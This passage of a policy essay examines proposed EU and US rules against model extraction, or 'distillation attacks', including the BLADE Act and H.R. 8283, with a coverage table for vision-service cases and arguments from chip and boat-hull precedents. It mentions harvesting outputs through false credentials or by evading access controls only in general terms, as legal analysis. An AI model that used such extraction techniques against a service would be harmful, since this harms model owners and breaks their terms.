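The rules may still change. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that would let companies refuse a request if granting it would create a high risk of their trade secrets reaching firms in countries with weaker protection. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes trade secrets as one of the two main points of dispute. EU governments' representatives discussed the issue on 8 June (Council of the European Union, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes the Council's compromise text as still open to negotiation.

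### Two bills in the US Congress

Two American bills would directly punish model extraction, but only by foreigners. The House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), dates from April. A committee advanced it on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Senate bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (S. 5252, the BLADE Act), followed in August and went to the Senate Banking Committee.

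Neither extraction bill was law on 5 December 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that lawmakers circulated parts of the BLADE Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* named three bills that congressional leaders had approved for the final package. All three concern chips and chip-making equipment, and the BLADE Act isn't among them. Both extraction bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

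The bills define the offence in almost the same way. It consists of extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authorisation in order to train or improve another model. The harvester must also have got around access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that specifically forbid training on outputs. The model's owner has to be American, and users must reach the model through an online interface or another interface that the owner controls. These definitions lead to some odd results:

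| Case | Would the bills cover it? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese car maker trains on a US vision service's outputs, against its terms | Yes |
| A German car maker does the same | Yes, since any foreign person who carries out such an attack is covered |
| A US start-up does the same | No |
| A Chinese company copies a German supplier's detector | No |
| A foreign rival records the bus of a car with a US-made detector | Unclear |
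| A foreign rival films the screen without having agreed to any terms | Probably not |

It is unclear whether the bills cover the bus case, because the detector runs on a computer the customer owns. Both bills describe a model that outsiders can host on their own technology only with the owner's specific permission. A supplier could argue that selling the camera system gives that permission, and a rival could argue that the bills concern online services.

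Under the US Senate bill, the Commerce Department would publish a list of attackers and add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. The President would also have to freeze their property in the US, but could waive these measures in the national interest. The bill gives operators no right to sue, so a perception supplier that lost an order to a foreign copy might see the rival cut off from American technology but would receive no compensation.

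MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a milder proposal from October, a House bill under which NIST and industry would agree on a definition of distillation attacks and publish voluntary standards for preventing them.

### The case for a new rule

Supporters of a new rule argue that existing law leaves an obvious gap. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Defend Trade Secrets Act probably too weak against large, coordinated campaigns linked to foreign governments. Tiwari is more concerned about American companies copying each other, which neither bill addresses. She proposes a federal law against systematic, large-scale extraction through authorised access when the purpose is to replicate a competitor's model. Research, compatibility testing and benchmarking would stay legal.

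The economic argument for a legal ban, as for a contractual one, is that copying discourages investment. Congress accepted a similar argument for computer chips in 1984. Chip layouts were expensive to design, but a competitor could photograph the layers and reproduce them cheaply. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act gave designers ten years of protection but let others take a chip apart, study it and use what they learned in an original design. A law on model outputs could likewise forbid bulk training on them for a few years while still allowing study and comparison.

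### The case that copying is ordinary competition

Opponents can cite an equally close precedent, *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft* (1989), which concerned a 1980s Florida ban on using a finished boat hull as a mould for making copies. Moulding let competitors reproduce an expensive design cheaply, much as harvested labels do. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because a state can't give patent-like protection to unpatented designs already on the market. It regarded reverse engineering as a useful part of competition. Congress can make such rules, and in 1998 it created a limited right in hull designs.

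Karim compares distillation to a student attending a professor's public lectures, taking notes and later teaching a condensed course. The comparison works well for an engineer who studies a rival's car to learn which situations confuse it, but less well for 16 million automated exchanges, because a student learns slowly and adds their own understanding. Still, copyright and trade secret law have long allowed companies to reproduce what a rival's product does, and the speed of copying alone is not a reason to change that.

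The House bill could also let a company widen the reach of federal sanctions by editing its own terms of service. The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill in principle but criticises its definition of the offence for relying too heavily on those terms. If a vision service banned all training on its outputs, a foreign robot maker that used them to train a steering model could face sanctions, even though it does not compete with the service.

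The case for a new rule is weaker for perception systems than for language models, because no one has publicly documented harvesting from a rival's cars. A broad ban would mostly affect people who study cars for other reasons, such as repairers and safety researchers. A narrower rule against using false identities or evading stated query limits would address the best-documented abuses and still let anyone buy a car and learn from how it works.
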